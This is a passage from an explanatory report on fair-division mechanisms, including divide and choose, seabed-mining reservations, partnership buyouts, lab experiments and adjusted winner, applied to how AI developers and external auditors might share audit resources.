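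Hiding preferences doesn't always help, however. In *Information Theoretic Cutting of a Cake*, Delgosha and Gohari (2012) allow the divider only two divisions. The safe one gives both parties exactly half, and the risky one creates two sides that neither party considers equal. The divider starts with the risky division and keeps using it as long as it has succeeded at least as often as it has failed. If the risky division offers the divider more than half on average, this strategy forms an equilibrium with the chooser's strategy of always taking its preferred side.

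Suppose both parties want the same side, which the chooser values at 70 points. An honest chooser gets 70 in the first round, after which the divider plays safe, so three rounds bring it 70 + 50 + 50 = 170. If the chooser hides its preference by taking the worse side first, the divider takes the same risk in the next two rounds, and the chooser gets 30 + 70 + 70 = 170. Lying therefore gains the chooser nothing over three rounds and loses it 20 points over two. But a divider with two options can't search for a midpoint, so the chooser has much less to hide than an auditor would.

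### Keeping both sides near half

Either party can also hold the other's long-run average to about half, whatever the other does. The divider's strategy relies on *Blackwell approachability*, a 1956 result by the mathematician David Blackwell. It concerns a player who wants to bring several running averages into a target region at the same time. If the player always has a move that pushes the averages back towards the region, however the opponent responds, the player can get them as close to it as they like in the long run.

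Here the developer doesn't know which kind of auditor it faces, so it keeps a score for every kind. Each score is the average that an auditor with those values would have received so far. The developer tries to keep every score at or below half by choosing a cut in each round that lowers the high scores. One of these scores is for an auditor with the developer's own values. Whatever that auditor doesn't get goes to the developer, so keeping its score to half also secures half for the developer. Since there are infinitely many possible valuations, Brânzei and colleagues use an endless list of approximations to them.

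The chooser's strategy is simpler. In the simultaneous version it tosses a coin, which gives each party half on average. In the sequential version it splits the line into about √*T* intervals that it values equally, and alternates between left and right separately for the cuts that fall in each interval. Two cuts in the same interval are nearly the same, so taking the left side once and the right side once gives each party about half of the two pools. If the chooser simply alternated from round to round, the divider would predict its choice and leave it almost nothing.

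The table gives the proven limits as fractions of the pool. Δ and δ are upper and lower bounds on the value per unit length that either party places on any stretch of the line.

| Who uses the strategy | Its own average is at least | The other's average is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Divider | 1/2 − 4/√(*T* − 1) | 1/2 + (5Δ + 11)/ln(2*T*/5) |
| Chooser | 1/2 − 1/√*T* | 1/2 + (Δ/(2δ) + 2)/√*T* |

These limits don't constrain either side over a handful of audits. With four rounds, the chooser's guaranteed average is zero, and its limit on the divider falls below the whole pool only after 25 rounds. The divider's limit on the chooser falls below the whole pool only after about 200 trillion rounds, even when Δ is as small as possible. Actual play might settle much sooner.

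An auditor also has little direct reason to use such a strategy, since it can secure half in every round by taking the better side. The strategy mainly reduces what the developer gets. It could still be useful as a threat, because a developer that expected it would gain little by searching and might go back to even splits, like the one in the first row of the earlier table, which gives the auditor 82.5 points.

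Both sides' average payoffs may also drift towards half without either side aiming for it. In *fictitious play*, each party looks at how often the other has made each move and responds as if that pattern will continue. In the simultaneous version, if the auditor has picked the right side more often than the left, the developer cuts at the far right end and keeps everything whenever the auditor picks right again. The auditor eventually switches to the left, and the developer follows. Brânzei and colleagues prove that both averages converge to half, with an error of at most 2√10/√*T* for the developer and √10/√*T* for the auditor after *T* rounds. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves these limits, but guaranteeing that the developer's average is within ten percentage points of half still takes 4,000 rounds.

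### Several cuts in each round

How much a developer can gain from a single cut depends on the order of the parts. If the order is first week, second week, credits, accelerator-hours, the auditor's midpoint is two thirds of the way through the second week, and a developer that knows this can keep only 53.3 points. With three cuts, it could set aside the credits and part of the first week for the auditor and keep 82.5 points.

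*Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert* (Brânzei and Phillips, 2026) finds that extra cuts raise what the divider can win but slow its learning.

| What the divider may do in each round | Total shortfall over *T* rounds against a chooser that always takes its preferred side |
|---|---|
| One cut | About log *T* |
| A fixed number of cuts, two or more | About √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors |
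| Any division at all | At least about *T*/(log *T*)² |

With one cut, the divider has to find a single number. With two cuts, it tries many positions for the left cut and, for each, searches for the right cut that would make the chooser indifferent. It then uses the best pair, shifted slightly in the chooser's favour. If the divider can divide the line in any way, the chooser's values may vary in ever finer detail, and one choice per round reveals too little about them. Brânzei and Phillips leave open whether the divider's average shortfall shrinks to zero in that case.

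The last row's result covers the worst case, though the row might seem the closest match for an audit pool, which has no natural order. The developer should learn much more quickly in the invented example, because the auditor's value is spread evenly within each of the four parts and the developer only has to learn how four numbers compare.

Brânzei and Phillips also show how a chooser can benefit from feigning milder preferences. Suppose the divider values the whole line evenly, while the chooser values the right half at 87.5 points but acts as if it were worth 75. A divider that believes this keeps 66.7 points instead of 71.4, and the chooser gets 58.3 instead of 50. The chooser has to take the side it values less only when choosing the better one would reveal its real values. A divider whose strategy works quickly against honest choosers seldom makes such divisions, so the chooser can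 keep up the pretence indefinitely with little loss.

### Few audits, changing models and shared knowledge

A developer with one audit a quarter wouldn't search for the midpoint, although the theory suggests it would. In the first example, repeating its second cut would earn it 50 + 75 + 75 + 75 = 275 points over four audits, compared with 218.75 from searching.

That second cut was a gamble, though. Suppose that after the first audit, the auditor's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100 on the developer's scale. The developer's best cut for a single further audit is then at 62.5, where the developer has a 75% chance of getting 62.5 points and a 25% chance of getting 37.5, for an average of 56.25. Seeing one earlier choice raises the developer's average by about six points, far less than full knowledge would.

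The auditor's values will also change as models and their risks do. *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem, in which a seller names a price in each round and sees only whether the buyer accepts. A price just above the buyer's value loses the whole sale, much as a cut just past the auditor's midpoint loses the developer the side it wanted. Because the buyer's value moves, the seller has to keep searching for it. If the value can move by a fraction ε of its full range in each round, the seller loses about √ε per round on average, or about ε^(2/3) if the movements are random with no trend. A 1% movement gives a loss of roughly 10% in the first case and 5% in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms.

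Gradual change in its priorities therefore gives an auditor only modest protection. If the auditor's midpoint of 82.5 could move by up to 5 points before the next audit, a developer that knew this could safely cut at 77.5. The developer would find it much harder to anticipate a new kind of risk that changed the auditor's priorities altogether.

Developers could also learn about an auditor's preferences from one another. In the model of Tamuz and colleagues, one chooser meets a different divider each day, and every divider can see the chooser's past choices. METR's pilot study covered four companies, so if METR had chosen a pile at each, the companies could have pooled four observations from a single exercise. An auditor that publishes what it asked for and what it received, as Transluce plans to do, also informs developers it has never worked with. Auditors can pool knowledge too. A developer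 that divides evenly reveals its midpoint with its first cut, and auditors that share this information could use it whenever one of them is the divider.

Tamuz and colleagues propose rules that limit what past choices reveal. One rule fixes a cut in the middle of the line on the first day. The divider adds one cut on each side of it, and the first and third slices form one pile while the second and fourth form the other. On each later day, the fixed cut goes through the middle of a stretch that was in every pile the chooser has taken so far. The chooser might care almost entirely about the part just to the left of the new cut or the part just to the right, so the divider can never be certain which pile the chooser will take. The divider can still make an even split, and it can still make a good guess, because an auditor that has taken the first week in five audits probably wants it in the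 sixth.

### Taking turns

The parties could instead take turns as divider. With the parts in the order used for the search, the auditor would be favoured twice if the developer made an even split in both audits. If each side makes an even split once, each gets 50 points as divider and 82.5 as chooser. If both know each other's values, each gets 82.5 as divider and 50 as chooser. Either way, both average 66.25 points over two audits. This matches the average from a coin toss without the risk that one side is unlucky, but both would still do better by agreeing directly on a division.

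Alternating who divides also speeds up learning. An auditor that divides evenly has to cut at its own midpoint, so the developer learns that midpoint in one round instead of needing about ten to estimate it closely. The auditor learns the developer's midpoint the same way, so the exchange is fairly even. If only one of them divided honestly, the other would have the advantage in later audits.

When the parties can't split individual items, they can sort them into two piles and swap piles at each audit. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) proves that with two parties and an even number of rounds, some sequence of divisions always leaves neither party envious overall. Within each round, removing a single item from the other party's pile would end any envy. In the earlier example with three indivisible items, both sides prefer the pile with the checkpoint and the server to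 the one with employee-level access. If they take turns getting the preferred pile, the developer gets 55 + 45 = 100 points over two audits and the auditor gets 60 + 40 = 100.

Taking turns with the checkpoint works only if the two audits matter equally. An auditor that gets the checkpoint for a minor update but not for a much riskier model has not had a fair turn. The parties could fix the order well in advance, but the developer will usually know first which release will matter most.

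## How the rule has worked in seabed mining, business break-ups and laboratory games

Judging by published terms, no AI audit has yet used divide and choose, so the evidence on how people use the rule comes from other settings. A United Nations treaty applies a version of it to seabed mining sites, business partners write it into their contracts, and researchers have paid students to use it in laboratory games.

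### Mining sites on the deep seabed

The seabed beyond national waters covers about 54% of the world's oceans, according to the International Seabed Authority, which controls mining there. Parts of it hold nodules, lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Without a rule for sharing, countries with survey ships could claim the best sites long before poorer countries were ready to mine. To prevent this, Annex III, Article 8 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires an applicant from a developed country to find enough seabed for two mines and give up half.

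A policy brief from the International Seabed Authority (2024) sets out the steps for nodules.

1. The applicant proposes an area of up to 150,000 square kilometres that is large and valuable enough for two mining operations. The area can be in several pieces.
2. The applicant divides it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its survey data to support the estimates.
3. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of independent experts, checks that the parts are equal and recommends which one the applicant should get.
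4. The Authority reserves the other part for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining arm.

The treaty adds an expert check to ordinary divide and choose, and "equal" means equal by an estimate that both sides can examine, not by the applicant's private valuation. An applicant could still hide that one part is richer than the data indicate. But it doesn't know which part the Authority will reserve, so it gains nothing on average unless it can predict the choice.

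By 2024, applicants had contributed 12 nodule areas totalling 1.39 million square kilometres. Seven came from governments and organisations that had explored the seabed before the treaty took effect, and five from later contractors. Seven contractors sponsored by developing countries, including Nauru, Tonga and China, have since received exploration rights to 502,411 square kilometres, or 36% of the total.

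It is much harder to tell whether the two parts of each site were equal in value. For four of the five later contractors, the reserved area and the area the contractor received differ in size by less than 3%. (The brief lists a larger gap for the fifth, the Belgian company GSR, but this may be a mistake, because it gives the same figure for another contractor.) Size is a poor guide to value, however, because some stretches of seabed have more and richer nodules than others.

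The survey data are too patchy to settle the question. Surveyors took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some areas and up to 100 kilometres apart in others. They also used different methods to measure nodule abundance, analyse the metals and map the seabed. In 2001, consultants for the Authority estimated that the reserved areas held about 5.4 billion tons of metal, but they thought the samples were too far apart to put the deposits into any of the standard categories of certainty. The Authority's own assessment in 2018 found that the data were still inadequate for this. Both studies covered only the reserved areas, so they couldn't show whether the applicants had kept better areas for themselves.

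Mining would eventually test whether the divided sites are equally good, but none had begun. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported in April that neither an international organisation nor the United States had authorised deep-seabed mining beyond national waters. More than three decades of experience with the rule therefore show only that applicants will divide sites and hand one over.

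When applicants had an alternative to dividing, nearly all of them took it. For two other kinds of deposit, sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, the Authority recognised that companies would struggle to collect enough data to identify two equal sites, so it let them offer the Enterprise a future stake in a joint venture instead. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of exploration activities* (2024), every sulphide applicant chose to offer a stake, as did every crust contractor except Russia, which contributed 3,000 square kilometres. A document containing the Authority's *Regulations on Prospecting and Exploration for Polymetallic Nodules in the Area* (2013) records that its council asked for a review of this option in July 2013, with a view to possibly aligning the rules for all three kinds of deposit.

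Offering a stake in a future venture appeals to the applicant because it costs nothing until the venture exists and doesn't require surveying a second site. If an audit law let developers promise money or future access instead of dividing the pool now, they would probably do so, and the auditor might have no share of the pool to use before the release.

There is also some dispute about who benefits from the reserved areas. Greenpeace (2020) alleged that subsidiaries of North American and European companies had sought arrangements with island states to gain access to these areas, and that secret terms made it hard to see what the states would get in return. The companies it named included DEME, the parent of GSR. GSR replied that all contractors working with the Authority are subject to a confidentiality condition. An auditor's share could similarly end up serving the developer, for example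 if the auditor used it for tests the developer wanted for its own purposes.

The mining rule has two advantages that an audit would lack. The treaty fixes the minimum size of the pool and the shares, whereas a developer and an auditor would have to negotiate them. The applicant also has no right to either site until the Authority grants it one, so it can't keep everything by refusing to divide, as a developer could. To put a developer in the applicant's position, a regulator would have to forbid a model's release until the developer had offered two piles, each large enough for a full audit.

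The requirement to hand over data on both parts would be easier to copy, but the seabed surveys suggest that disclosure may not be enough to compare the parts if each developer collects its data differently.

### Buying out a business partner

The Texas shootout, in which one partner names a price and the other buys or sells at it, can also cover several assets. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a real-estate company with two partners, where one partner makes two piles and the other picks one. The first pile contains one property and an obligation to pay $1.5 million, and the second contains the other property and the right to receive that payment. Under the agreement, the divider can reject any request to adjust the terms.

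Money makes indivisible assets much easier to share, because a payment can balance piles of unequal value. A developer could offset employee-level access by adding cash to the other pile. But an auditor that took the cash would be giving up access in exchange for money from the company it was supposed to judge.

The shootout doesn't always give the firm to the partner who values it more. Preston McAfee's *Amicable divorce* (1992) showed this for partners with private values, and Van Essen and Wooders attribute inequitable and inefficient outcomes to the unequal roles of divider and chooser. In the earlier example, where each partner's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a divider with value *x* does best by naming a price of *x*/4 + 1/8 for half the firm. The other partner buys if its value is more than twice the price, which is *x*/2 + 1/4. If *x* is 0.8, the cutoff is 0.65,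 so a partner with a value of 0.7 buys the firm even though the divider values it more.

The chance of a mistake is the distance between *x* and the cutoff, |*x*/2 − 1/4|. This averages 1/8 over all values of *x*, so one shootout in eight would give the firm to the partner who values it less. The average loss is only 1/96, or about 1.6% of the value the partners would get if the firm always went to the one who values it more, because mistakes happen when the two values are fairly close.

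María-Angeles de Frutos and Thomas Kittsteiner showed in 2008 that partners can avoid this loss by first bidding for the right to choose. Choosing is worth more to the partner whose value is further from the middle of the range, so that partner wins. A divider with a value of 0.6 then knows that the chooser's value is either below 0.4 or above 0.6. At any price from 0.2 to 0.3 for half the firm, a chooser below 0.4 will sell and one above 0.6 will buy, so the firm goes to the partner who values it more. A developer and an auditor would find this hard to copy because they would need something to bid with, and the developer has far more of almost anything they could use.

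The more relevant finding for audits, from Brooks and colleagues, is that partners rarely trigger Texas shootouts, even though the clauses are common in business contracts. In the paper's model, the firm would be worth more with a single owner, and only one partner knows its value. The partners prefer simple offers, which the other side can refuse, because naming a buy-or-sell price gives away too much of the gain from ending the partnership.

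An invented example shows why. Two equal partners own a firm that is equally likely to be worth 80 or 120 while they run it together. It would be worth 10 more if one of them owned it all. Only one partner knows which value is correct. The table shows what the uninformed partner can expect.

| Uninformed partner's move (invented example) | Result if the firm is worth 80 | Result if the firm is worth 120 | Average |
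|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Name a buy-or-sell price of 55 | 35 | 55 | 45 |
| Offer to buy the other half for 41 | 49 | 60 | 54.5 |

If the uninformed partner names a price of 55, the informed one sells when the firm is worth little and buys when it is worth a lot. No other price gives the uninformed partner more than 45 on average, so it would rather do nothing than trigger the clause. The simple offer is better because the informed partner accepts it only when the firm is worth 80. When the firm is worth 120, the informed partner refuses, the partnership continues, and the two miss out on a gain of 10. Brooks and colleagues predict such failures, and their experimental data support the theory.

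The partner that knows the firm's value would lose less by naming the price. In the example, it would name 45 or 65, which is half of what a single owner would have. If the other partner then bought or sold at random, each would average 55. Landeo and Spier point out that contracts usually don't specify who must name the price. They find that leaving this open leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes when one partner is better informed, and their experiments support the finding.

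This suggests that the rules for an audit should also specify in advance who divides, and when. If divide and choose were only an option in the contract, a developer would probably offer the auditor a fixed package instead, much as developers do now. The auditor might accept for fear of getting no access, and then the clause would never be used.

The case for making the informed side divide is weaker in an audit than in a business break-up. Splitting a firm in half leaves the partners where they started, so the uninformed partner can't use an equal split to protect itself. An auditor can protect itself this way, as the earlier example with a hidden problem showed.

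### Students cutting imaginary cakes

The treaty and the contracts don't show whether people who play divide and choose actually divide evenly. Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018), in *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, tested this in two laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. In the first, at the University of Essex, 133 people played against computer programs that always acted straightforwardly, although the players didn't know this. In the second, at Mannheim and Heidelberg, 114 people played against one another.

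The cake was a line on a screen. The parts a player wanted were marked in green and worth 120 points in total. Each player divided the same cake seven times with the same opponent, and could see what the opponent wanted only in the last two rounds. Players earned money according to their points. Before cutting, they received a hint that an even cut would guarantee them 60 points, while an uneven one might give them more or less.

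Many players ignored the hint. Even in the first round against the programs, more than half of the cutters divided unevenly. Strategic cutting became more common in later rounds across the procedures in the study, as players learned about their opponents.

In the first experiment, strategic cutters averaged 86 points and straightforward ones got 60. The researchers had picked values that favored strategic cutting. The cutter wanted nothing in the last 170 of the cake's 600 units, and the program's midpoint was at about 480. A cut anywhere from 430 to just before 480 would therefore have given the cutter all 120 points and left the program at least half of its possible points. An even cut gave the cutter 60 points and the program 120.

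| Two-player cut and choose | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 7, with the opponent's values visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cutter's average points against a program | 68 | 82 | 89 |
| Share of those divisions that left the cutter envious | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Average points when people played each other (cutters and choosers) | 90 | 94 | 99 |
| Share of divisions with envy when people played each other | 4% | 5% | 2% |

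Over all seven rounds, cut and choose produced envy in 7% of divisions in the first experiment and 4% in the second. Nearly all of this envy should be among cutters who lost a gamble or made a mistake. The rate was higher in the first experiment partly because every human player in it was a cutter.

Other procedures left more people envious. In a two-player version where both players cut and the division falls halfway between the cuts, the envy rates were 18% and 24%. With three players, even a procedure that should prevent envy if everyone is straightforward led to envy in 29% of divisions in the first experiment and 16% in the second. A developer dealing with two auditors at once would face this harder three-player problem.

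The players learned, but not very efficiently. A cutter who started with an even cut and then halved the remaining range each time, as in the search described earlier, would have got about 60, 90, 105, 112 and 116 points in the first five rounds, or 97 on average. The players averaged 77. Even after they could see the program's values, they averaged only 87 out of a possible 120 points in the last two rounds. When people played each other, the gains from learning were smaller and the statistical evidence for them was weak.

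Most cutters made basic mistakes. If a chooser takes the right-hand piece after a cut at one point, cutting further left next time can only give the cutter a smaller piece. Only 24% of cutters in the first experiment and 30% in the second avoided every mistake of this kind, while 38% and 53% made at most one.

An auditor would be unwise to rely on a developer being this clumsy. The students had about an hour and small stakes, while a developer could study the auditor's past reports and use a computer to plan its division. But the students also played seven rounds against an opponent whose values never changed, an advantage a developer is unlikely to have.

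The game was also simpler than an audit in ways that favoured the rule. Players knew exactly what each piece was worth to them, nobody cared what the other player received, and the computer delivered every piece in full. The low rate of envy therefore shows that the procedure can work when most of its assumptions hold. The experiments can't show how often an auditor would be happy with its choice and later discover that the other pile was better.

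Research on items that people can't split is less consistent. Kyropoulou and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Gerald Schneider and Ulrike Krämer compared divide and choose with two more sophisticated methods that also used money. The sophisticated methods were fairer and more efficient when participants followed the instructions honestly, but no better than divide and choose when participants could act strategically. Nicolas Dupuis-Roy and Frédéric Gosselin (2011) found that three simple methods, including divide and choose, gave significantly fairer results than four methods with mathematical guarantees. In an earlier study, they attributed the poor results of methods with such guarantees to people changing their minds and valuing items differently in combination than separately, both of which can also happen in an audit.

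Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser wrote in 2024 that an experiment was under way on a game much like the one in their theory, where the divider has only estimates of the chooser's values. That game is closer to an audit than those in earlier experiments, but no results appear to have come out yet. The results could show whether real dividers spread goods over both piles to reduce their risk, as the theory recommends, or put what they want most in one pile and hope the chooser takes the other.

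## Other ways to make the same split

Divide and choose requires little of either side, but in the invented example it can leave both with 50 points when another division would give the developer 70 and the auditor 75. Other rules are meant to recover the lost points by changing who divides, bringing in money, or having a neutral party compare the two sides' values. Most need more information, which gives each side more to lie about. As before, the developer values the first week, the second week, the credits and the accelerator-hours at 20, 40, 10 and 30 points, and the auditor values them at 40, 15, 35 and 10.

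### Reversing the roles or bidding for them

As shown earlier, an auditor that divides and knows the developer's values gets 82.5 points and leaves the developer with 50. But if the auditor were wrong and the developer valued the first week at 40 and the second at 20, the developer would take the pile the auditor wanted, leaving the auditor with half of the second week and the accelerator-hours, worth 17.5 points.

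Tossing a coin for the role, or taking turns over several audits, gives each side the advantage half the time. An auction can instead compensate the side that doesn't get the advantage. Suppose one unit of money is worth one point to both sides, and the higher bidder becomes the divider and pays half its bid to the other. If each side knows the other's values, dividing is worth 32.5 points more than choosing, so each bids up to 32.5. The winner pays 16.25, and both end up with 66.25 points for certain, which is the average from a coin toss.

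In *Fair Division with money and prices*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2022) study auctions for items that the parties can't split, when neither side knows the other's values. Their two-party version of Divide and Choose has three steps.

1. Each party bids to be the divider, and the winner pays half its bid to the other.
2. The divider sorts the items into two piles.
3. Each party says what payment would make the two piles equally good for it. The rule assigns the piles in the way that leaves the most money over, and the parties share that money equally.

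A cautious party with additive values bids zero, because neither role guarantees it more than half. Every way of sorting the items is also equally safe for it, so the result depends on luck. Both sides end up with 72.5 points, including cash, if the divider puts the first week with the credits, and 50 if it puts the second week there instead.

Under another rule, Bid and Sell, each party names a price for the whole pool. The lower bidder becomes the seller and divides its bid into prices for the separate items. The other party buys whichever items it wants at those prices, and the seller keeps the money and the unsold items. A cautious party that values the pool at the sum of its items' values bids half that sum and, if it becomes the seller, prices each item at half of what the item is worth to it.

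In the example, both sides bid 50. If the developer becomes the seller, its prices are 10, 20, 5 and 15. The auditor buys the first week and the credits for 15, so it has 75 − 15 = 60 points and the developer has 70 + 15 = 85.

With additive values, both rules guarantee each party half of the pool's value, but Bid and Sell usually finds better divisions. Bogomolnaia and Moulin report simulations with two cautious parties and up to seven items, in which Bid and Sell captured 95–99% of the best possible total on average. Divide and Choose captured 80–90% when both parties valued the items less together than apart, and 45–60% when one party valued them less together and the other valued them more together.

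Under either rule, a developer that knew the auditor's values could do much better than a cautious one. As the seller, it could charge 15 for the second week and 10 for the accelerator-hours, so that the auditor had no reason to buy them. It could then charge 25 in total for the other two items. The developer would end up with 95 points and the auditor with 50.

Both rules guarantee less to a party that needs many items together. With four items, Bid and Sell guarantees only a fifth of their value to a party that needs all of them, but four fifths to a party satisfied by any one. Bogomolnaia and Moulin consider this fair because the less demanding party leaves more for the other. But an auditor may have good scientific reasons for needing days, credits and chips together for a test.

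Relying on money is a bigger problem for an audit. Suppose each of the developer's points is worth ten units of money and each of the auditor's is worth one. The developer bids 500 and the auditor 50, so the auditor becomes the seller. Its prices are low enough for the developer to buy everything, and the auditor ends up with 50 units of cash and no access. Bogomolnaia and Moulin consider it an advantage that Bid and Sell gives everything to a party that values every item much more than the others do. In an audit, this would favour the richer side and leave the model untested.

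### Cutting between the half-marks

A neutral party can treat the two sides equally without using money. The two sides lay the pool out along a line, and each privately reports its half-mark, the point that divides the line into two parts it values equally. The neutral party cuts midway between the marks. The side whose mark is further left gets the left-hand piece. The computer scientists Yoshifumi Manabe and Tatsuaki Okamoto called such procedures "meta-envy-free" because neither side envies the other's role.

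Suppose the order is accelerator-hours, second week, first week, credits. The developer's half-mark is in the middle of the second week, and the auditor's is five eighths of the way through the first week. The midpoint between these marks is one sixteenth of the way into the first week, so the developer gets the accelerator-hours, the second week and ten and a half hours of the first. This gives the developer 71.25 points and the auditor 72.5.

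The order of the parts greatly affects the result. If the line runs first week, second week, credits, then accelerator-hours, both half-marks are close together in the second week, and the same rule gives the developer 51.7 points and the auditor 50.6.

Bhattacharya and Khare prove that if each side gets the piece containing its own half-mark, every cut between two different half-marks is envy-free and is efficient among divisions with one cut. However, the midpoint rule rewards lying. With the first order, a developer that knew the auditor's half-mark could report one just to the left of it and get almost 82.5 points. If the developer reported a mark just to the right of the auditor's, it would receive the right-hand piece, worth about 17.5. This is the same gamble as in divide and choose, except that here both sides can take it. In the student experiments, the midpoint rule left many more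 people envious than ordinary cut and choose did.

The *surplus procedure* of Brams and colleagues requires more information, because both sides must tell a referee how much they value every stretch of the line. Each side gets the piece from its own end of the line to its half-mark, and values that piece at 50 points. The referee then cuts the surplus, which is the stretch between the two half-marks, so that both sides get the same proportion of the value they each place on it. If that proportion would be less than half, the side that values the surplus more gets a larger share.

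In the example with the first order, both sides value the surplus at 32.5 points. The referee cuts one twelfth of the way into the first week, which gives each side two thirds of the surplus, or 21.7 points, bringing its total to 71.7.

When Brams and colleagues call their procedure strategy-proof, they mean only that no lie is sure to make a party better off whatever the other side's values are. Hill (2008), in *Cutting Cakes Correctly*, points out that every fair procedure passes this test. If both sides had identical values, at least one would get no more than half, and that could be the liar. Under the surplus procedure, too, a developer that knew the auditor's half-mark could report a half-mark just short of it and get almost 82.5 points.

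### Adjusted winner

*Adjusted winner*, a procedure devised by Steven Brams and Alan Taylor, doesn't need the parts to be in any order. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) reports that people have used it in divorce settlements and that New York University patented it. Each side tells a mediator how much it values every part, and both sides' values must add up to the same total. The mediator then divides the pool in two phases.

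1. Each part goes to the side that reports the higher value for it. The developer gets the second week and the accelerator-hours, worth 40 + 30 = 70 points. The auditor gets the first week and the credits, worth 40 + 35 = 75.
2. The side with more points gives some back until the totals are equal, starting with the part for which its own value is the smallest multiple of the other side's. The auditor values the first week at twice what the developer does and the credits at three and a half times, so it gives up some of the first week.

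If a fraction *t* of the first week moves to the developer, the totals are equal when

70 + 20*t* = 75 − 40*t*,

so *t* is 1/12. The developer gets fourteen hours of the first week, and each side ends up with 71.7 points.

When both sides are honest, adjusted winner produces a division that is envy-free, equitable and Pareto efficient. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is the only procedure that is always efficient and equitable and never splits more than one part. Adjusted winner also gives the worse-off side as many points as possible.

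To get this result, the developer has to report its values in full, including any losses it expects from the auditor's findings. The mediator would have to keep that report secret.

The equal totals also depend on the auditor knowing its own values. In the earlier example, where the model has a problem that shows up only after fine-tuning, the auditor's share would really be worth 38.3 points, which is better than the 27.5 it got from a well-informed divider but still less than half. Unlike the guessing mechanism described earlier, adjusted winner isn't designed to correct for this ignorance.

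### A false report that pays

The developer can gain by understating how much it wants the parts it would receive anyway. If it knows the auditor's values, it can do this by reporting figures very close to them.

| Part (invented example) | Developer's true value | Developer's false report | Auditor's honest report | Developer's final share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First week | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% |
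| Second week | 40 | 16 | 15 | 100% |
| Credits | 10 | 33 | 35 | 0% |
| Accelerator-hours | 30 | 11 | 10 | 100% |

The developer still gets the second week and the accelerator-hours, but it now appears to value them at only 27 points. The first week is a tie, and the mediator gives it to the auditor. To make the totals equal, the mediator then moves 60% of the first week to the developer, so that each side appears to have 51 points. By its true values, the developer has 70 + 12 = 82 points.

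A cruder lie also works. If the developer reports 30, 30, 20 and 20, it gets 77.1 points and the auditor gets 60.7. The developer doesn't need exact knowledge to do this, only a good idea of which parts it wants more than the auditor does.

When the developer tells the more careful lie, the auditor gets 51 points. Aziz and colleagues show that an honest party always gets at least half. The division is envy-free according to the reports, so an honest party never prefers the other's share, whatever the other side reports.

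A side that lies does not have this protection. Suppose the developer makes the careful false report, but the auditor's values are the other set from the failed gamble, 30, 40, 20 and 10. The mediator gives the developer the credits and 67% of the first week, together worth 23.4 points to it. It would have got 60 with an honest report. If both sides lie, both can do badly. For example, if each reports the other's true values, each receives mainly what it wants least and ends up with 28.3 points.

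Aziz and colleagues find that strategic lying needn't waste much when both sides know each other's values. If one side can break ties in its own favour, the procedure always has equilibria, and all of them are envy-free and efficient by the true values. In each equilibrium, the two sides' combined points are at least three quarters of what they would be if both reported honestly. The paper leaves open what happens when the parties don't know each other's values, which is the more likely case in an audit.

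### Selling an item instead of splitting it

Adjusted winner may need to split one item, which is impossible if that item is a checkpoint. Bredereck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, let the mediator sell some items and divide the proceeds to make the two sides' totals as equal as possible. Each sale requires time, paperwork or other resources, and the mediator has a limited budget for these.

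In the earlier example with indivisible items, the developer values employee-level access, a checkpoint and a reserved server at 45, 35 and 20 points, and the auditor values them at 40, 35 and 25. If ties go to the auditor, ordinary adjusted winner first gives the developer the access, worth 45 points, and the auditor the checkpoint and server, worth 60. It would then have to move about a fifth of the checkpoint to the developer to equalize the totals. Suppose the mediator can instead rent the server to someone else for money worth 20 points to either side. The developer then gets the access and money worth 5 points, and the auditor gets the checkpoint and money worth 15, so each has 50 points.

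This division is also envy-free, but Bredereck and colleagues show that some cases have no envy-free solution even with sales. In their example, both sides prefer the same one of two items, either item would sell for only 20 points, and the mediator can sell only one. If it sells neither, the side without the preferred item envies the other. If it sells one, the side without the remaining item envies the other, because even all the money from the sale would be worth less to that side than the item.

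Selling works better in a divorce than in an audit. In the example, the auditor gets money instead of a server it could have used for testing. The money won't help the auditor before the release unless it can buy computing that runs the same unreleased model. The access and the checkpoint would be even harder to sell, since the only eager buyers might be the developer's competitors.

### The price of honest reporting

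Ideally, neither side could gain by lying. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) proves the result mentioned earlier, that no rule without randomness can prevent such gains and also guarantee each party half of a cake. The paper constructs six cases and shows that no such rule can meet both conditions in all of them. The result holds even if the rule can throw away some of the cake or guarantees slightly less than half.

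But the proof depends on letting the parties report where on the cake their values change. Bu and colleagues point out that if everyone agrees on a list of uniform parts, the rule can give each party an equal share of every part. Neither side then has anything to report, and the division is envy-free. In the invented example, each side gets 50 points.

Accelerator-hours and credits are fairly uniform, but days with a model differ in value because an early finding leaves more time for follow-up. An auditor that is asked which days matter most to it can lie. The parties could instead agree in advance on a fixed pattern for sharing the days, but the two halves might then be unequal.

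Sharing every part equally gives up all the gains from the parties' different preferences. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, by Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), shows how to recover a little of them by discarding some resources. It compares each party's result with what they would get from the division that maximises the product of the parties' values, which in the example gives the developer 70 points and the auditor 75. For any number of parties, the paper's main rule makes honest reporting each party's best strategy and gives everyone at least 37% of what they would get from that division. No such rule can guarantee more than 50%.

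For two parties, the rule works by cutting each side's share to reflect what its presence costs the other. The auditor would have 100 points if it were alone and has 75 with the developer there, so the developer keeps 75% of its own share. The auditor keeps 70% of its share for the same reason. Each ends up with

70 × 75 / 100 = 52.5 points.

Each side's result is the product of the two values divided by 100. The rule picks the division with the largest product, so a lie can only reduce the liar's result.

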